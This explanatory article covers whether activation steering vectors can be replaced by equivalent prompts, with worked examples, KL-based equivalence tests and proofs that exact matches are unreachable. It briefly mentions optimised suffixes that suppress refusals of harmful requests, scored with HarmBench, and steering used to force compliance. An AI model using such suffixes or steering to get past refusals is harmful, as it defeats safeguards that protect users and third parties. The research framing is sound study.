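# Converting a steering vector into a prompt, and whether the prompt reveals side effects

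## What a steering vector does, and what it would mean to replace it with a prompt

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state, while the model is producing text, to change its behaviour. People have used these vectors to switch the language a model answers in, and to make it more or less likely to refuse requests or tell users what they want to hear. The model's weights don't change. A prompt can also change behaviour, but it does so as text in the model's ordinary input.

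Converting a steering vector into a prompt means finding a text that makes the unsteered model behave as it does with the vector. Steering requires access to the model's internals at every step of generation, but a prompt also works for people who only have a chat window. People can also read a prompt more easily than the few thousand numbers in a vector. If the matching prompt contains an instruction that the vector's makers never mentioned, the vector may have an effect that they never noticed.

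For example, a steering vector can make a model answer English questions in German. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) built such a vector, then searched for and found strings of tokens that made the unedited models also answer mostly in German.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, one of the small models in Akar's experiments, has 26 layers. The model has one vector, called the activation, at each layer and token position.

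Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the activation; both add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, accordingly write the activation at layer $\ell$ as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step between the parts):

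$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and each later term is what one layer contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Steering works because a vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum, and layers 11 to 26 process it as they would the output of an earlier layer. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again, so an edit at one step can also change everything that comes later.

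### The steering formula

The edit itself is one addition:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and position, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The formula doesn't specify where to add $v$, and practice varies. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, note that people often add it at every token the model generates. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define steering as adding it at every position, including the user's text. Akar tried to match a much narrower edit, which adds $v$ at four layers and only on the few formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer. Even with the same $v$ and strength, these are three different edits, so a prompt that matches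 one may not match the others.

A steering vector's effect depends on its strength as well as on where it is added. The term "steering vector" goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), where it meant a vector that makes a frozen model produce one particular sentence. The paper also reports that the difference between vectors for positive and negative restaurant reviews could flip the sentiment of a new sentence. A later retrospective, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), gives examples from GPT-2, an early and very small model. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, the sentence "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged, and at 1.5 and 2.0 the desserts were "very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" was also unchanged at the weaker strengths, then became "the taste is bitter and bitter",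 and finally broke down into "taste is bitter taste is bitter". That breakdown is part of the vector's effect at that strength, so a prompt that produced a fluent complaint about the food would match the intended behaviour but not what the vector actually does.

### Building a vector by difference of means

Most of the vectors that matter here come from a simple recipe. One collects pairs of texts, one member with the behaviour and one without, runs them all through the model, records the activation at a fixed layer and position, and averages the differences:

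$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

For the German vector, Akar used Dolly, a public set of instructions with responses, and paired each German question and answer with its English counterpart. Akar recorded the activation at the second-to-last token of each response. The edit is applied at four layers, so there is a separate vector for each. Akar had first tried Turkish but gave it up because the models knew too little of the language.

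A made-up example with activations of only three numbers shows what the recipe does.

| Pair | German version | English version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4, 3) | (0, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (4, −1, 0) |

The average difference is (3, 0, 1). At strength 2, steering adds (6, 0, 2), so an activation of (0, 2, 1) becomes (6, 2, 3).

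Real activations have thousands of unlabelled coordinates, but suppose that in this example the first coordinate tracked the language of the text and the third its formality. The vector would then push strongly towards German. It would also push slightly towards formal writing, because the German answers in this sample happened to be more formal. The second coordinate drops out because its differences cancel. The vector includes anything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, whether or not its makers had it in mind.

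Im and Li prove that, of all constant vectors, the mean difference brings the shifted negative activations closest to the positive ones, measured by average squared distance. The argument is short. If $d_i$ are the differences and $\bar d$ their mean, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert d_i - v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert d_i - \bar d\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2,$$

and only the last term depends on $v$, so the best choice is $v = \bar d$. In the example the other term equals 2, and no constant vector can get below that. Pair 3 is one of the places where the error sits: its German version was no more formal than its English one, yet the vector raises the formality coordinate there too.

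This result concerns distances between activations and doesn't by itself show an effect on behaviour. Im and Li also tested behaviour, using multiple-choice questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. For refusal, the mean difference led to the intended answer 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 64% for one along the direction in which the differences vary most. Akar cites other work that rates the mean difference lower, but used it because no alternative was clearly better.

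### How a prompt acts instead

A prompt adds tokens to the model's input without directly editing any activations. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a request to include references to programming constructs and data structures comes before the user's question about how to make a cake. The added tokens have their own activations, and later positions pick up information from them through attention.

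Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare the two routes inside a single attention head, one of several units that do this work in parallel at each layer. The position doing the reading supplies a query vector $q$. Every position it can read from supplies a key $k_j$, which determines how much weight it gets, and a value $u_j$, which is the information it passes on. The head's output is a weighted average:

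$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j u_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. A prompt token puts a new term into both sums. Steering changes the key and the value of a token that was there already.

For example, suppose the head can read from only one token, with weight 1 and value (1, 0). Its output is (1, 0). Adding a prompt token with weight 3 and value (0, 4) changes the output to the weighted average, (0.25, 3). Steering could produce the same output without a new token by changing the existing token's value to (0.25, 3). But the query is different at the next position, so the weights are too. If both weights are now 1, the output with the prompt is (0.5, 2), while the output with steering is still (0.25, 3).

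Zhu and Zhu prove more generally that some edit to one existing token can reproduce the effect of one added prompt token on an attention head's output. The proof requires a condition on the model's matrices and holds all other activations fixed. They do not claim that this extends to the whole model. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch grew as the query moved away from the one they had fitted the edit to. Their theorem also covers only the conversion of a prompt into an edit. The reverse is harder because an edit can take any real values, while a prompt must consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

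Measurements also show that a prompt's effect varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took responses that a model had written under a steering prompt and computed the activations at each response token twice, with the prompt present and with it removed. The difference is the prompt's effect, expressed in the same terms as a steering vector. With prompts for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, this difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A constant vector adds the same amount at every token where the experimenter applies it. So a prompt and a vector can lead to similar answers while changing the activations in rather different ways.

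### The two questions

The steered model is a model with a steering vector added at fixed layers, positions and strength, and the unedited model is the same model without the vector.

1. Is there a text that, added to the user's input, makes the unedited model behave like the steered model?
2. Does that text show behaviours that are missing from the list the vector's authors gave, either to someone who reads it or in tests of the unedited model under it?

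Saying that a prompt "behaves like" a steering vector requires specifying a set of inputs, because the vector's effect varies between inputs. The effect depends on the activation the vector is added to and on how later layers process the sum, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a vector can work on some inputs and fail or even have the opposite effect on others. Mishra and colleagues ask whether any text can put the model into the same internal state as the vector does, which is a stricter requirement than similar behaviour because different internal states can lead to the same words.

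The prompt "Answer in German" may well make the model answer in German, but we would learn almost nothing about the German vector from it, because whoever wrote it started from the vector's label. In the made-up example above, the steered model would write German in a slightly stiff register, and a model prompted with "Answer in German" would have no particular reason to. "Answer in formal German" would match better, and the word "formal" would name the side effect. To learn anything new from a prompt, we have to start the search for it from what the steered model does, or from its activations.

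The same caution applies when a vector is built from a prompt. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) builds vectors from the activations of instructions such as "Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style." The original instruction is the natural first candidate for a matching prompt, but its effect can differ from the vector's. The vector is an average, injected at a chosen layer and strength and only while the model generates, and any of those choices can cause a difference.

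Whether a matching prompt exists also matters for security. Researchers have used steering to make models comply with harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues stress that ordinary users of a closed model control only the text, so such a demonstration does not show that those users could do the same. A prompt that had the same effect would show that they could.

### What "base model" means here

Here, "base model" means the same model without the steering vector. Elsewhere, the term usually means a model that has only been pretrained to continue documents, with no further training to follow instructions. A model can fit both definitions, but the Gemma model in Akar's experiments, for example, is instruction-tuned.

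The form of a matching prompt depends on whether the model is instruction-tuned or purely pretrained. An instruction-tuned model receives text inside a chat template, which uses marker tokens to show where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. An instruction such as "Answer in German" will probably work on it. A purely pretrained model has no template, so its prompts are plain text for it to continue, as *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes. It also doesn't reliably follow a bare instruction, so *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives such models three worked question-and-answer pairs before the real question.

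A matching prompt for the German vector would then probably be a document fragment, such as three English questions with German answers followed by the user's own question. This would be harder to use for finding side effects, because the three answers would also have a length, a tone and a degree of formality, and a reader couldn't tell from the text which of these the match depends on. Akar's search would also need to change, because it compares activations at the template's marker tokens, which a plain document doesn't have.

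Instruction tuning leaves much of a model's internal mechanism intact. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning, looking at the ten most influential attention heads in each of two groups involved in agreeing with the user. Seven of the ten were the same in one group and nine in the other. Steering can also make a pretrained model behave more like a tuned one. A LessWrong post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, reports vectors that made the purely pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base end its turns properly and refer to itself as an AI assistant. A prompt that replaced those vectors would have to produce the same behavior in a model that only continues documents, perhaps by using a transcript of an assistant at work.

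## Deciding when a prompt and a vector count as equivalent

A prompt can match a steering vector in its effect on the model's internal state, on the model's next-token probabilities, or only on how the answers seem to a reader. Evidence for one kind of match doesn't establish another. Akar, for example, searches for text that reproduces the steered activations but evaluates that text by the model's answers.

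### Four tests

Most of what people could mean by equivalence falls under four tests. From the strictest to the loosest, the prompted model and the steered model must have

- the same activations, in every layer after the edit and at every position that feeds into the answer;
- the same next-token distributions, so that at each point in an answer every possible next token has the same probability in both;
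- the same behaviour profile, meaning equal rates of a wide set of behaviours, including some that nobody expected the vector to change;
- the same rate of the listed behaviour, such as answering in German.

On a given set of inputs, a prompt that passes one of these tests also passes those below it, but it may fail those above it. Equal activations give equal next-token probabilities, and so equal rates of every behavior.

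For the made-up vector that produces slightly formal German, the prompt "Answer in German" would pass on the listed behaviour but fail on a profile that included formality. "Answer in formal German" might pass on both and still fail on next-token distributions. This could happen, for example, if the prompted model usually opened with a polite phrase, the steered model went straight to the answer, and the profile didn't cover opening phrases.

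Real prompts that mean nearly the same thing can also produce very different output distributions. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 a set of 100 texts that the open chat model Vicuna had written from a single instruction, and asked it to guess the instruction. For "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI", GPT-4 guessed "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" Most readers would accept an answer to one as an answer to the other. Yet the divergence between the two prompts' output distributions was 14.0, where 0 means identical. A half-garbled string found by automatic search was closer to the original instruction, with a divergence of 4.3.

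The same search also finds prompts that produce similar outputs but different activations. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained simple classifiers to distinguish these prompts from the originals using the activation at the last token. The classifiers were highly accurate even with only a few coordinates of the activation, but close to chance at distinguishing one set of natural prompts from another. The prompts wouldn't pass a strict test of equal outputs, since their outputs were only similar, but they show that a prompt can come close to another in output without coming close in activations.

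According to a proof by Mishra and colleagues, the activation test cannot be met exactly. Akar uses a relaxed version, the squared distance between the two sets of activations at the edited positions.

### Measuring the gap in next-token distributions

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $S(w)$ is the steered model's probability for the next token $w$, and $Q(w)$ the prompted model's, then

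$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}S(w)\,\ln\frac{S(w)}{Q(w)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

To compare whole answers, one samples answers $y_i$ from the steered model for a set of user inputs $x_i$. At every token one then asks both models for their next-token distributions, giving both the same answer text so far. With $N$ tokens in all, the divergence per token for a prompt $p$ is

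$$D(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(S(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\,\big\|\,Q_p(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\big)$$

The text has to come from the steered model. The expected sum over positions then equals the divergence between the two distributions over entire answers. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to limit how far steering moves a model from its unsteered behaviour. The figures of 14.0 and 4.3 above are for whole texts, so one would have to divide them by the texts' lengths before comparing them with a per-token value.

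A divergence of 0.1 nats is hard to interpret without a reference point. The share recovered compares it with the divergence when there is no prompt, $D(\varnothing)$:

$$R(p)=1-\frac{D(p)}{D(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect match gives 1. A prompt that does nothing gives 0, and one that makes matters worse gives a negative number.

Suppose that only two tokens in an answer matter. The first is the opening word, which is either "Die" or "The". The second is the word for "you", which in German is "Sie" if formal and "du" if informal. All the numbers in this example are invented.

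| | "Die" / "The" | "Sie" / "du" | KL at opening | KL at "you" | $D$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered model | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 | | | | |
| No prompt | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.376 | 0.193 | 1.284 | 0% |
| "Answer in German" | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.193 | 0.107 | 92% |
| "Answer in formal German" | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 97% |

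The first divergence, for instance, is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.05)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.95)=2.376$.

"Answer in German" recovers 92% while missing the side effect entirely. The listed behaviour accounts for nearly all of the total, so anything else can change the percentage only slightly. To find side effects, it makes more sense to divide by $D$ for the plain instruction. On that scale, "Answer in formal German" closes 70% of the gap that "Answer in German" leaves.

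At the word for "you", the model with no prompt does as well as the model with the plain instruction. The answer is already in German by then, and the unedited model will probably continue in German. Most tokens in a long answer are like this, so the average can be small even if the unprompted model would never have started in German. Reporting the first few tokens separately avoids this problem.

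The direction of the divergence also matters, because $D(p)$ is better at detecting behaviours that the vector adds than behaviours that the prompt adds. Suppose the steered model adds a warning to 20% of its answers, while the prompted model does so with a probability of one in a million. At the token where the warning starts, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. If the models are swapped, so that the steered model almost never warns and the prompted model warns 20% of the time, the divergence is only 0.22 nats. To catch behaviours that the prompt adds, one should also sample from the prompted model and measure the divergence in the other direction.

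Melamed and colleagues estimate the divergence by averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the sampled texts. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can even be negative. For the opening word in the example, under "Answer in German", a sampled "Die" contributes $\ln(0.90/0.95)=-0.054$ and a sampled "The" contributes $\ln(0.10/0.05)=0.693$. Nine samples in ten are therefore negative, although the true value is 0.021. Amini and colleagues instead sum over the whole vocabulary at each sampled position, as the formula for $D(p)$ does. They prove that this is still correct on average and never has a higher variance, and it needs no additional computation.

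Even an exact divergence depends on the texts it averages over. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matches the size of interventions by their average KL on neutral sentences, but warns that interventions with equal KL there may not disrupt behaviour on a task equally. A small divergence also doesn't show that a particular behaviour is present, so the behavioural tests are needed as well. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the researchers tried to steer a model to particular target answers and measured the KL between its steered and unsteered distributions. The KL was below 12 in all seven successful runs, but also in 12 unsuccessful ones.

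### Inputs, baselines and judges

A prompt found by searching on one set of questions may work only on those questions, so the comparison needs inputs that weren't used in the search. It also needs to be made separately for each input, because a vector's effect can reverse from one input to another. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reports such reversals for every behaviour it covers. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports them for vectors built from seven types of prompt, although the vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average. If a vector makes refusal more likely on half the inputs and less likely on the other half, the overall refusal rate might not change, and a prompt with no effect would then match the vector on that rate.

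A yes-or-no score can also be too coarse, because a rate can't rise above 100% however strong the vector is. If there are two fixed answers, one with the behaviour and one without, a finer score is the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the propensity and defines steerability as the slope of the average propensity against the strength of the vector. A prompt has no such slope, so it has to match the vector's propensity at one strength.

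The baseline for a prompt found by search is a plain instruction written from the vector's label. Zhu and Zhu cite several comparisons in which ordinary prompting competes with common steering methods, and sometimes beats them, when text quality is taken into account. If "Answer in German" does as well as a suffix found by search, we haven't learned anything from the search that we didn't already know from the label.

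A prompt equivalent to a steering vector should score about the same as the steered model. If the steered model answers in German 85% of the time, a prompt that gets German answers 99% of the time is a worse match than one that gets them 85% of the time. *Prompts have evil twins* reports that GPT-4 gave the top mark to Vicuna's answers under 71 of 100 prompts found by search. The target there would be the original prompts' score, which the paper doesn't report, so we can't tell how far 71 falls short.

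A second sample from the steered model shows how much its score varies by chance. With a true rate of 85% and 50 answers in each sample, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so a prompt that scores 80% where the steered model scored 86% could be an exact match. The steered model's KL from itself is zero by definition, so that can't serve as a baseline for the divergence, but computing $D(p)$ on both samples shows how much the result depends on which texts were sampled.

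We can also compare the gap between the prompted and steered models with the gap between paraphrases of the same prompt. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), paraphrasing multiple-choice science questions moved the log-probability of the target token by 2.49 on average in Qwen1.5-4B, a factor of 12 in probability. This isn't a KL divergence, so we can't compare the numbers directly. But if paraphrases of a candidate prompt differ from each other as much as the candidate differs from the steered model, we can't learn much about the vector from the candidate's exact wording.

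The result can also depend on the judge. Akar's suffixes against refusal do well if success means avoiding a list of refusal phrases, but only partly succeed according to HarmBench, a stricter classifier that checks whether the model actually complied with a harmful request. Akar also ran a classifier over the published outputs of an earlier suffix method, got much lower success rates than its developers had reported, and attributes the difference to the choice of judge. Judges can also be wrong. In the KL example above, 3 of the 12 runs counted as unsuccessful were correct answers that the evaluator had miscounted, for reasons such as how the model splits "St." into tokens. Such errors are easier to spot if two different judges each see both the steered and the prompted answers.

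### Can behaviour single out one vector?

Passing all the tests on behaviour does not show that a prompt describes the vector, because a different vector might have passed the same tests.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that there are always infinitely many such vectors. For a small edit, the change in the logits $o$ is approximately linear:

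$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If $Jv_0=0$ for some direction $v_0$, then $J(v+cv_0)=Jv$ for any number $c$, so the steering vectors $v$ and $v+cv_0$ produce the same outputs to first order. Such directions exist whenever the rank of $J$ is lower than the number of coordinates, and Venkatesh and Kurapath expect this to be true of large models.

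They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they built a vector $v$ from 50 contrast pairs, added it at the middle layer, and had a classifier score the answers to 100 new prompts. Then they added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to $v$ and compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. An earlier listing of the work, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports the result as 95–100% of the original steering effect.

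In a larger run with 50 random directions per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten combinations of trait and model were above 0.2. In a comparison of the mean-difference vector with one along the direction in which activations varied most, $d$ stayed below 0.27, even though the two vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they look. A random vector of length 1 may be tiny next to $v$. If $v$ had length 10, adding the random vector would turn $v$ by less than six degrees, and the behaviour would hardly change even if only one direction could produce it. The averages are also about what chance would give. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by an average $|d|$ of 0.11, or less if the samples share their prompts. The small differences between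 the two extraction methods could mean that both vectors work equally well or that neither has much effect, and the scores for that comparison don't include the unsteered model. In a further test on different kinds of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the kind of prompt that the vectors came from. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation in the denominator, which should make $d$ smaller.

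A check on the raw logits used orthogonal vectors of the same length as $v$, which is a much harder test. The table shows four of the ten rows from this check. The last column, which is not from the paper, combines the first two distances as the sides of a right-angled triangle.

| Model and trait | Adding $v$ to the unsteered model | Adding an orthogonal vector to $v$ | Replacing $v$ with a random vector | Triangle estimate |
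|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 57.78 | 59.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 165.91 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 136.58 | 135.4 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 119.98 | 85.01 | 128.02 | 147.0 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that adding an orthogonal vector moves the logits 27–53% less than replacing $v$ with a random one. Replacing $v$ should move them further, because it both removes $v$ and adds another vector. The triangle estimate assumes that these two changes are unrelated and about as large as the first two columns suggest, and it comes within 15% of the measured distance in all ten rows. These figures don't show that the orthogonal directions are inert, and in Qwen, adding one moves the logits about as far as the steering vector did.

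But logit distance can overstate a change in behaviour, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Entesari and colleagues show that, for a small edit, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A KL comparison between $v$ and $v$ plus an equally long orthogonal vector would show how much of the logit change affects the probabilities.

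### How far the first-order argument carries

The algebra is right for one prompt and a small edit, but the claim is broader. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give equal outputs for every prompt and every strength. Because the Jacobian $J$ changes with the prompt, a direction that has no effect on one prompt can have a large effect on another. To have no effect on any prompt, it would have to lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian.

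The paper gives an "effective rank" of 59 for Llama's middle layer, which has 4,096 coordinates. If each prompt's output responded to 59 directions, and different prompts responded to unrelated ones, roughly 70 prompts would be enough to cover the whole space, leaving no direction inert for all of them. Real prompts probably respond to many of the same directions, so shared inert directions may well exist, but the proof doesn't establish that they do.

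The 59 counts the directions in which activations varied noticeably across 200 prompts, which is also different from the rank of a Jacobian. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two spaces coincide, and there is no strong reason to expect them to. A coordinate that stays near zero in all ordinary text can still have a large effect when changed, and steering pushes activations to places that ordinary text may not reach. If they took one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's space would show no variation, however the model used it.

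An effect that is zero to first order can still grow with the square of the steering strength, so ten times the strength gives a hundred times the effect. The paper tested strengths up to 3, again with added vectors of length 1. A direction that doesn't affect the next token may still influence later ones through attention.

A weaker conclusion, that a few average scores can't determine the vector, holds even if no directions are inert. If an experimenter measures five scores, each places one linear condition on the vector to first order, and five conditions can't determine 4,096 coordinates. In the made-up example, where the first coordinate tracked language and the third formality, a test that scores only language can't distinguish $(3,0,1)$, which makes the German slightly stiff, from $(3,0,-4)$, which makes it very casual. A prompt search that scored only language might return "Answer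 in German" for both.

Behavioural tests therefore identify a set of possible vectors, and the choice of tests determines how large that set is. This matters less for finding side effects than for interpreting the model's internals, because two vectors that produce the same behaviour on every input have the same side effects, and it makes no difference which one a prompt describes. Problems arise when vectors match on the tested inputs but differ on others. Comparing full next-token distributions on varied inputs rules out far more of these vectors than comparing the rate of one behaviour, since every token position adds conditions that a vector must meet.

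Prompts have the same ambiguity. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) computes the divergence of every prompt up to a set length for small models that predict sequences of two symbols. Many prompts close to the best one had nearly the same divergence, and there were more of them when longer prompts were allowed. If the same is true of ordinary language models, a search will return one of many texts that fit about equally well. A word like "formal" would then be much better evidence of a side effect if it appeared in the results of several independent searches rather than only one.

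## Why an exact match is out of reach, and what that leaves open

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can receive about $10^{102}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. That number is finite, and each prompt produces just one activation at a given layer and position. Activations lie in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, so the ones that prompts can produce in the unedited model are isolated points. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a steering vector almost always moves an activation from one of these points to a point that no prompt produces.

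Counting alone doesn't prove this. Whole numbers are isolated points too, yet adding 2 to a whole number always gives another whole number. Something similar could happen with steering vectors, because researchers build them from the model's own activations. It does happen with a single contrast pair, where the vector is $h^{+}-h^{-}$. Adding it to $h^{-}$ gives $h^{+}$, which the positive text produces without steering. A proof has to show that such coincidences don't occur with the vectors people use in practice.

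### Different prompts give different activations

Mishra and colleagues start from a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. It states that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same activation at their last token. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) contains a similar result for models with random, untrained parameters, and Nikolaou and colleagues extend it to trained ones.

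The argument holds the prompt fixed and treats the activation as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series, as polynomials and exponentials do. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$ with last-token activations $r(s;\theta)$ and $r(s';\theta)$, the squared distance between them is then real-analytic as well:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

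A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof of this standard fact. So one only needs to find a parameter setting where the two prompts give different activations. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues choose parameters so that every layer contributes nothing and the two tokens have different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of making $h(\theta)$ zero.

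A toy model with one parameter behaves the same way. Suppose one prompt's activation is $\theta$ and another's is $\theta^2$. The two are equal only at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$, so if $\theta$ is drawn from a bell curve, they match with probability zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent almost surely doesn't move the parameters to such exceptional values, because a training step can stretch or fold the space of parameters but can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Their theorem covers plain gradient descent, including the mini-batch version, but developers usually train large models with adaptive variants such as Adam, so direct tests are useful. Among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two with the same last-token activation at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001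 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, while their threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

Injectivity also makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the recorded activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. In GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average.

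### From injectivity to steered activations

Let $r_i(s)$ be the unedited model's activation at position $i$ of prompt $s$, and $\tilde r_i(s)$ the steered model's. The central claim of Mishra and colleagues is that

$$\Pr\left[\tilde r_i(s)=r_k(s')\right]=0$$

for any two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and any positions $i$ and $k$. There are only countably many prompts and positions, and countably many events of probability zero still have probability zero when taken together. The claim therefore covers every candidate prompt at once.

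If the steering vector is random, a counting argument is enough to rule out an exact match for an edit at one layer. The edit $\lambda v$ would have to equal the difference between two reachable activations. There are only countably many such differences, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling any of them. Mishra and colleagues also use the analytic argument here. They define $g(\theta,v)$ as the squared distance between the steered activation and the candidate's. This function equals $h(\theta)$ when $v=0$, so it can't be zero everywhere.

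A difference-of-means vector depends on the parameters, so it isn't random once they are fixed. For an edit at one layer with strength 1, the squared distance is

$$g(\theta)=\lVert r_k(s';\theta)-r_i(s;\theta)-v(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Because $v(\theta)$ is a weighted sum of activations, $g$ is again real-analytic, so finding one parameter setting with $g>0$ completes the proof. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by switching off most of the network and choosing the embeddings by hand.

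The toy model shows why the theorem requires at least two texts on each side of the contrast. Let $s$ have activation $\theta$ and $s'$ have $\theta^2$. If these are the only two texts, then $v=\theta^2-\theta$, steering $s$ gives $\theta^2$ whatever the parameter is, and $g$ is zero everywhere. Now add a second pair, with a positive text at $\theta^4$ and a negative one at $\theta^3$. The vector becomes $\tfrac12(\theta^2+\theta^4-\theta-\theta^3)$, and the gap between the activation of $s'$ and the steered activation of $s$ is

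$$\tfrac12\,\theta(\theta-1)(1-\theta^2)$$

This is zero only at $\theta=-1$, 0 and 1, so a random parameter will miss it.

The proof also assumes that the texts vary in length and that no position has the same token in all the positive texts or in all the negative ones. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical contrast sets, but it isn't strictly true for chat models, whose template puts the same marker tokens at the start of every prompt. The result probably still holds, because the proof uses the assumption only to exclude very unusual sets, such as one in which every positive text ends in one particular token and every negative text in another.

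One could also choose a vector deliberately, by taking the difference between the activations of two prompts at one position. Steering then produces a reachable activation at that position. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next one:

$$\tilde r_i(s)=r_k(s')\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr\left[\tilde r_{i+1}(s)=r_{k+1}(s')\right]=0$$

The same vector would have to equal the difference between the two prompts at both positions, and these differences are almost never the same.

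This limit comes from using a constant vector. An edit that varies from token to token can match a prompt exactly by adding, at each position, the difference between the activations recorded with and without the prompt. Zhu and Zhu find a milder form of the limit inside a single attention head. Their edit replaces one added prompt token and still matches its effect when the query changes, unless the query changes along one or two particular directions. Each further prompt token can add another such direction, so the effect of a long prompt is harder to match with a fixed edit.

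### How the experiments looked for a prompt

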